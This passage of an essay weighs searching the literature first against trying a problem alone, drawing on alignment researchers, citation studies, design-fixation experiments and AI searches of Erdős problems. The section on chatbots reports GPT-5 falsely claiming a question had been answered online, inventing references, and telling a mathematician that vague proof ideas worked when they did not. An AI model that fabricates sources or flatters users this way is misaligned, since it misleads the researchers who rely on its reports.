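The discussion under the physicist's post then turned to alignment. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, who works on AI safety, thought the advice was broadly right for the field, particularly for its many young researchers. He added that chatbots had already made it easier to understand earlier work but had done much less for original thinking. A researcher who posts as TsviBT replied that this was the exact opposite of the truth. He wrote that people should learn from what others have done for most goals, but that alignment is so hard and so poorly understood that they should try to solve it from scratch.

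Cirstea offered Wentworth's research on natural abstraction as a test case. According to AISafety.info's *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis*, if the hypothesis is true, even a very powerful AI will think in concepts that humans can understand, which could make alignment much simpler. Cirstea considered Wentworth's research better than most attempts to start from scratch. But he argued that most of the relevant work had come from outside LessWrong and would continue to, so a newcomer interested in the idea should start with that outside work.

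He pointed to *Position: The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a machine learning paper which argues that different AI models are coming to represent the world in the same way. It surveys many earlier findings of this kind and adds its own finding that, as image models and language models get larger, they match more closely in which things they represent as similar, even though one kind learns from pictures and the other from text. This is close to what Wentworth's hypothesis would predict.

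TsviBT conceded that there might be a strong case for leaving the machine learning side of the hypothesis to machine learning researchers, but doubted that their papers would help with its more philosophical side. He also thought Wentworth's programme was a poor example of starting from scratch, and probably mostly wasted effort.

Cirstea seems to be right on the narrower question of whether trained networks converge on the same concepts. People can measure this, and many with better equipment than an independent researcher are doing so. A survey of experiments won't settle what a concept is or which ones an AI would need to share with us. Even so, Cirstea's example is mainly about where to read. Someone who had followed Wentworth's advice and thought about the problem for a month would still need to know that the useful papers are mostly outside LessWrong and use the term "representations".

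When TsviBT is thinking well, he might read one paragraph and then think for an hour. He prefers philosophy, linguistics or theoretical biology to machine learning papers. He worries that readers absorb a field's basic assumptions without noticing. This is harmless for an engineer, but he thinks it's catastrophic in alignment, where he believes the assumptions are bad.

TsviBT gives fuller instructions in a later post, *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*. He advises newcomers to read some of Eliezer Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing on alignment and then not very much more. He wants them to spend their time inventing complete proposals for safe AI and working out why these and some proposals from the literature fail. He says he offers this advice without evidence. It comes from about a decade of work on a problem he doesn't think anyone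 is close to solving, so nobody can yet point to a success that came from following it.

### Advice for a first project

Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, gave more practical advice in 2025, after supervising more than 20 papers. He thinks researchers need to understand what is already known about a problem, but beginners shouldn't try to master the literature before they start. For a first project or two, he suggests they read a few key papers and rely on a mentor for the rest. Deep knowledge takes a long time to build, and it comes more easily after some hands-on work.

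Nanda then expects a period of exploration, when researchers run many quick experiments without a definite hypothesis. Beginners often think they are stuck because they have no clear next step, but he considers this normal at this stage. That complicates namespace's rule that being stuck usually means you haven't read enough, because in a field where an experiment takes an afternoon, you may only need to run more experiments.

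Nanda suggests that people without a mentor replicate a published paper and then extend it, which combines reading and trying from the first day. He also calls the AI research tools from Google and OpenAI invaluable for literature reviews, especially in unfamiliar fields. In those fields, however, a beginner is least likely to notice that the tool has missed an important paper.

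## What the evidence says about when to search

Part of the disagreement is about quantities that people can at least estimate, and a rough rule helps to keep them apart. Neither namespace nor Wentworth uses this rule, and it's only bookkeeping. Searching first pays when

p × q × h > s + c

Here p is the chance that useful prior work exists, q is the chance that you would find it, and h is the hours it would save you. On the other side, s is the hours the search takes, and c is what you lose by not trying alone first, converted into hours.

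Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider has an idea that would take 100 hours to work out. They think there's a 60% chance something useful exists and a 50% chance they'd find it if it does. Finding it would save them 80 hours, so the expected saving is 0.6 × 0.5 × 80 = 24 hours. If the search takes 8 hours and they value the lost practice at 10 hours, the total is 18 hours, which is less than the expected saving, so they should search first. If they don't know the field's vocabulary and their chance of finding it is only 30%, the expected saving falls to 14.4 hours and they shouldn't.

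But someone who means to search eventually will spend those 8 hours in either case, so s cancels out. Searching first is again better, with an expected saving of 14.4 hours against a 10-hour benefit from trying first. Search time therefore matters mostly to people deciding whether to search at all. Much of the dispute is about how long the attempt lasts. If they would try for only a day before searching, searching first can save at most that day. At a 50% chance of finding the work, the expected saving is 0.6 × 0.5 × 8 = 2.4 hours. Even if a day of trying gives only half the benefit, or 5 hours, trying first is still better.

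### How often people miss prior work

Medical trials offer a good way to measure this, because a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many trials, also shows which earlier trials each one could have cited. *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research* (Robinson and Goodman, 2011) used 227 meta-analyses covering 1,523 trials, and counted only predecessors more than a year older. The median trial cited 21% of them. Of the 1,101 trials with at least five predecessors, 23% cited none and another 23% cited one. The median number of citations was two, regardless of how many trials there were to cite.

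In this sample p is 1 by construction, and the researchers presumably had libraries and colleagues. But they may have known about the trials they didn't cite. Robinson and Goodman couldn't find out why trials went uncited, and acknowledged that researchers might have used them in planning. *The citation of relevant systematic reviews and randomised trials* looked at published plans for trials and found that 41% cited a review or an earlier trial that had informed the design, which is better but still less than half.

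*Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021* found that, among 4,003 trials, the share citing a systematic review rose from 35.5% in 2007–08 to 71.8% since 2020. This share is probably a fairer measure than Robinson and Goodman's, since citing one good review can replace citing dozens of trials.

The most famous single case of missing earlier work also comes from medicine. Tai (1994), in *A mathematical model for the determination of total area*, presented a method for calculating the area under a curve, such as a patient's blood glucose over time. You divide the area into rectangles and triangles and add them up. If the reading is 90 at the start and 150 half an hour later, the rectangle is 90 × 30 = 2,700 and the triangle is 60 × 30 ÷ 2 = 900, for a total of 3,600. Multiplying the average of the two readings, 120, by 30 minutes gives the same answer.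 This method is the trapezoidal rule, and Baio (2014), in *Ground-breaking!?*, remarked that anyone who has taken basic calculus should recognise it.

The journal *Diabetes Care* published the paper anyway. A search for metabolic curves might not have found the rule, but a mathematician could have named it in a few seconds. Still, h was small here, because working out the trapezoidal rule takes only an afternoon. The main harm was to Tai's reputation, which the formula above leaves out.

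Even specialists miss papers in their own subject. As a graduate student, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney spent some time on a problem posed by Paul Erdős and recommended it to other students as a beautiful one. He eventually found that a 1976 paper had solved it. The paper was titled "On a problem of P. Erdős", which didn't identify which of Erdős's thousands of problems it solved.

It's harder to say how often people on LessWrong reinvent things, because critics and defenders disagree about what counts. In the 2024 discussion that Byrnes joined, one alleged example was "epistemic status", a note telling readers how far to trust a post. The critic said that "confidence level" means pretty much the same thing. A commenter replied that it doesn't, because if two people disagree about a claim in physics, you can know exactly how confident each of them is and still learn something from hearing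 that one is a physics professor. Likewise, "this is in the field's textbooks" describes where a claim comes from without giving it a probability.

The commenter is right about this example, which also shows why q is lower in some fields than others. Anyone can check that Tai's sum equals the trapezoidal rule, but deciding whether two loosely defined concepts are the same can take work, even with both in front of you.

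### What reading first costs

The usual argument for a large c is that other people's answers narrow your own thinking. The information theorist Claude Shannon said that a newcomer will sometimes see the solution to a problem you've worked on for months, because you are stuck in one way of thinking. Researchers who study design have tested a version of this and found that people who have seen an example tend to produce ideas that resemble it, an effect they call fixation.

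The standard experiment dates from work by David Jansson and Steven Smith in 1991. As *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024) describes it, one group receives a design problem with an example solution, and a control group receives the problem alone. The group that saw the example produced less flexible and less original designs.

Later results are more favourable to reading. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined 43 design studies. Seeing examples led people to borrow from them and come up with fewer categories of ideas, as fixation predicts. But their ideas were more novel, and those who copied more tended to have better ones. The benefits were greater when the examples were fewer and less common, and a single unusual example helped most. Sio and colleagues suggest that such an example leads people to explore one remote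 area in depth instead of moving between several.

*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) summarises several studies comparing open design contests, where entrants can see the leading entries, with blind ones. Open contests produce better entries on average but substantially less original ones. This may still be compatible with the evidence above, because all entrants see the same leading entries, and Sio and colleagues found that uncommon examples help most. If that's right, an outsider worried about fixation should start with one unusual paper rather than the ten most cited.

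How examples are presented also matters. In *Formulating or Fixating*, Chan, Ding and colleagues (2024) gave 182 people an exploratory problem with examples to consult. Those who saw the examples in a list did worse and fixated more than those who saw them placed within the space of possible solutions. The second group was also more likely to use the examples to work out how the problem was structured. Search results come as a list, so this gives some support for thinking briefly about a problem before searching, since you then have a rough map on which to place what you find. However, the experiment supplied the map and didn't ask people to draw their own.

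*How Visualization Designers Perceive and Use Inspiration* (2025) notes that experiments have found fixation in professionals as well as students, and that everyone's designs draw on things they've already seen. Someone who avoids the literature still starts with some examples, as Turner did with his vases.

It is unclear how much of this applies to research. A design brief has many acceptable answers, and the experimenters treat variety as good in itself. A programmer who needs to resolve dependency conflicts only wants a method that works, so c is probably close to zero in that case.

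The experiments are more relevant to a preparadigmatic field, where people are looking for new ways to frame a problem. The contest results also suggest that an entrant who studies the leaders will probably do better, but will leave the organiser with a less varied set of entries. If everyone entering alignment research reads the same few posts first, each of them may benefit, but together they may explore fewer ideas. A lone researcher with six months of funding has little reason to take this into account, though a grantmaker might.

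Wentworth advises trying a problem first to get more out of the reading afterwards, and an experiment that counts original ideas can't test that benefit. So the evidence suggests that c is modest where it comes from fixation, but there is very little evidence about c where it comes from understanding.

### What AI search found in mathematics

Searching takes far less effort than it did in 2020. The best-documented case involves Erdős's problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved.

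eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that on 12 October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the company's GPT-5 model "superhuman at literature search" after it found that Problem 339 had been solved twenty years earlier. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then reported ten such finds among problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, described these in a post as solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Futurism's *Do the Math* reported that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" and that Weil deleted the post. The Decoder explained that "open" on Bloom's site only means that Bloom doesn't know of a solution.

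The search, which Sawhney and Sellke describe in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), worked very well. They gave GPT-5 a link to each problem, or a screenshot, and told it to look for a solution even though the problem was labeled open. It found published solutions to 10 problems and notable partial progress on 10 more. They saw no invented references, though GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial results.

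Some of these papers would have been very hard to find by keyword. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper that lists many other problems and has about 700 citations, but GPT-5 found the solution on the first query. The paper that settles Problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor the problem, and proves a more general result in different terms. The answer to Problem 1043 is in a brief aside between two theorems. Most of the proof is in an earlier German paper, which GPT-5 translated so that Sawhney and Sellke could check it.

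This directly addresses the outsider's vocabulary problem, because you can state a problem to the model without knowing what anyone calls it. The main limitation is that Erdős's problems are unusually precise, so a mathematician can check whether a paper answers one.

The site listed 685 open problems at the end of that month, so roughly 3% of the searches found something useful. Sawhney and Sellke say that "open" usually means at least one professional has already looked for a solution and failed. For a newcomer's idea that nobody has checked, p should therefore be much higher.

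*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports counts from a wiki that tracks AI activity on the Erdős problems. AI produced results with little human help on 81 problems. People later found comparable literature for 24 of them, and nobody has found any for the other 57. So about 30% of these apparently new results had a precedent, and the share can only rise as people find more. Problems that an AI can solve may well be easier than average, which would make precedents more likely, but the same is probably true of a newcomer's first ideas.

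### What it missed

On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted a proof of Erdős Problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from an AI model. Barreto was a Cambridge undergraduate, and Price had left college before finishing. Barreto believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own before any human did. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) quotes Barreto's reply, in which he asked everyone on the site to put more effort into literature search and admitted this had now happened to him twice.

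Problem 333 was still marked as open, so Sawhney and Sellke's search two months earlier should have covered it, yet it isn't among their finds. GPT-5 had apparently missed a paper by Erdős about an Erdős problem. The following month a team led by Google DeepMind, which had screened 700 of the open problems, reported old solutions to nine more by Quanta Magazine's count, along with four new ones. (*From Solvers to Research* divides the same 13 into eight old and five new.)

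Bloom and others now post failed AI searches on the site, and Sawhney and Sellke call these a "soft certificate" that a solution probably isn't in the literature. That seems about right, though the searches can miss existing solutions. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, used AI agents to check that its problems were still open, but dropped one after a second review found the answer already in the literature.

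### When a chatbot supplies the idea

A chatbot can also leave researchers unaware of prior work. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory they had been curious about for years. It first gave several faulty arguments and falsely claimed that one of them had already asked the question on a web forum and received an answer. It eventually produced an elegant, correct proof of half of the result, and they found the other half themselves. They then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the whole result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was the same as his.

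When asked in a new query whether it knew anything about the question, GPT-5 Pro gave the right answer and cited Alon's paper. The people asking already knew of the paper, so this isn't a fair test. But it suggests that it's worth asking for the literature separately, in a new conversation, even when the chatbot has just produced a convincing proof.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers similarly found that GPT-5 rarely invented references, and that even the invented ones could help him find real papers. Once it cited a nonexistent paper by an author who had written on closely related topics. When he complained, it gave him a highly relevant paper but got the authors' names wrong, though he could tell it was the paper he needed. He also found that when he gave the model a vague idea for a proof, it would say the idea worked and fill in details that didn't hold up when checked.

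People without that training are in a worse position. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets, but Barreto has helped him find mathematicians willing to check them. Bloom describes a growing number of papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI generated, checked and wrote up the proof, and which no human has read. Even when a proof is correct, it can be hard to tell how much of it is new. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) introduce a benchmark that fixes the problems, budgets and tools in advance, but they say this still doesn't reveal how much of a solution was already in the literature the model learned from.

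### Whether cheap search changes the order

Fast search has mostly removed the excuse for never searching. If a query takes ten minutes, s is close to zero, and hardly any serious project is too small to justify a search. But s was never a strong reason to try first, since people who try first and read later still spend that time searching.

The increase in q, the chance of finding the work, is a better argument for searching early. In the invented example, q was 30%, and the search wasn't worth the time for someone who wouldn't otherwise have searched at all. If an AI tool raises q to 50% and cuts the search to one hour, the expected saving is 24 hours against 11 hours spent. For someone who mainly wants a working result, that is reason enough to search early.

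For someone who wants to understand the problem, c matters more, and AI may have increased it. A search engine returns papers you still have to read, whereas a chatbot often gives you the answer, and sometimes a finished proof. In the 2024 experiment on AI and fixation, 60 people worked on a visual design task. Those with an AI image generator stuck more closely to the initial example and produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas than those without one. Gowers compares language models to calculators, which are much more useful to people who can do the arithmetic themselves. He is most comfortable asking for help with things he could almost certainly do alone with a bit of time.

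You can get most of the benefit of an early search and still attempt the problem yourself if you ask the tool only whether a published solution exists and what the field calls the problem. You can tell it not to explain the answer, then leave the paper unread for a few days. Knowing that a solution exists is a hint, but a fairly small one. If the tool finds nothing, you can start work with somewhat more confidence, though Barreto's experience is a good reason to search again before announcing anything.
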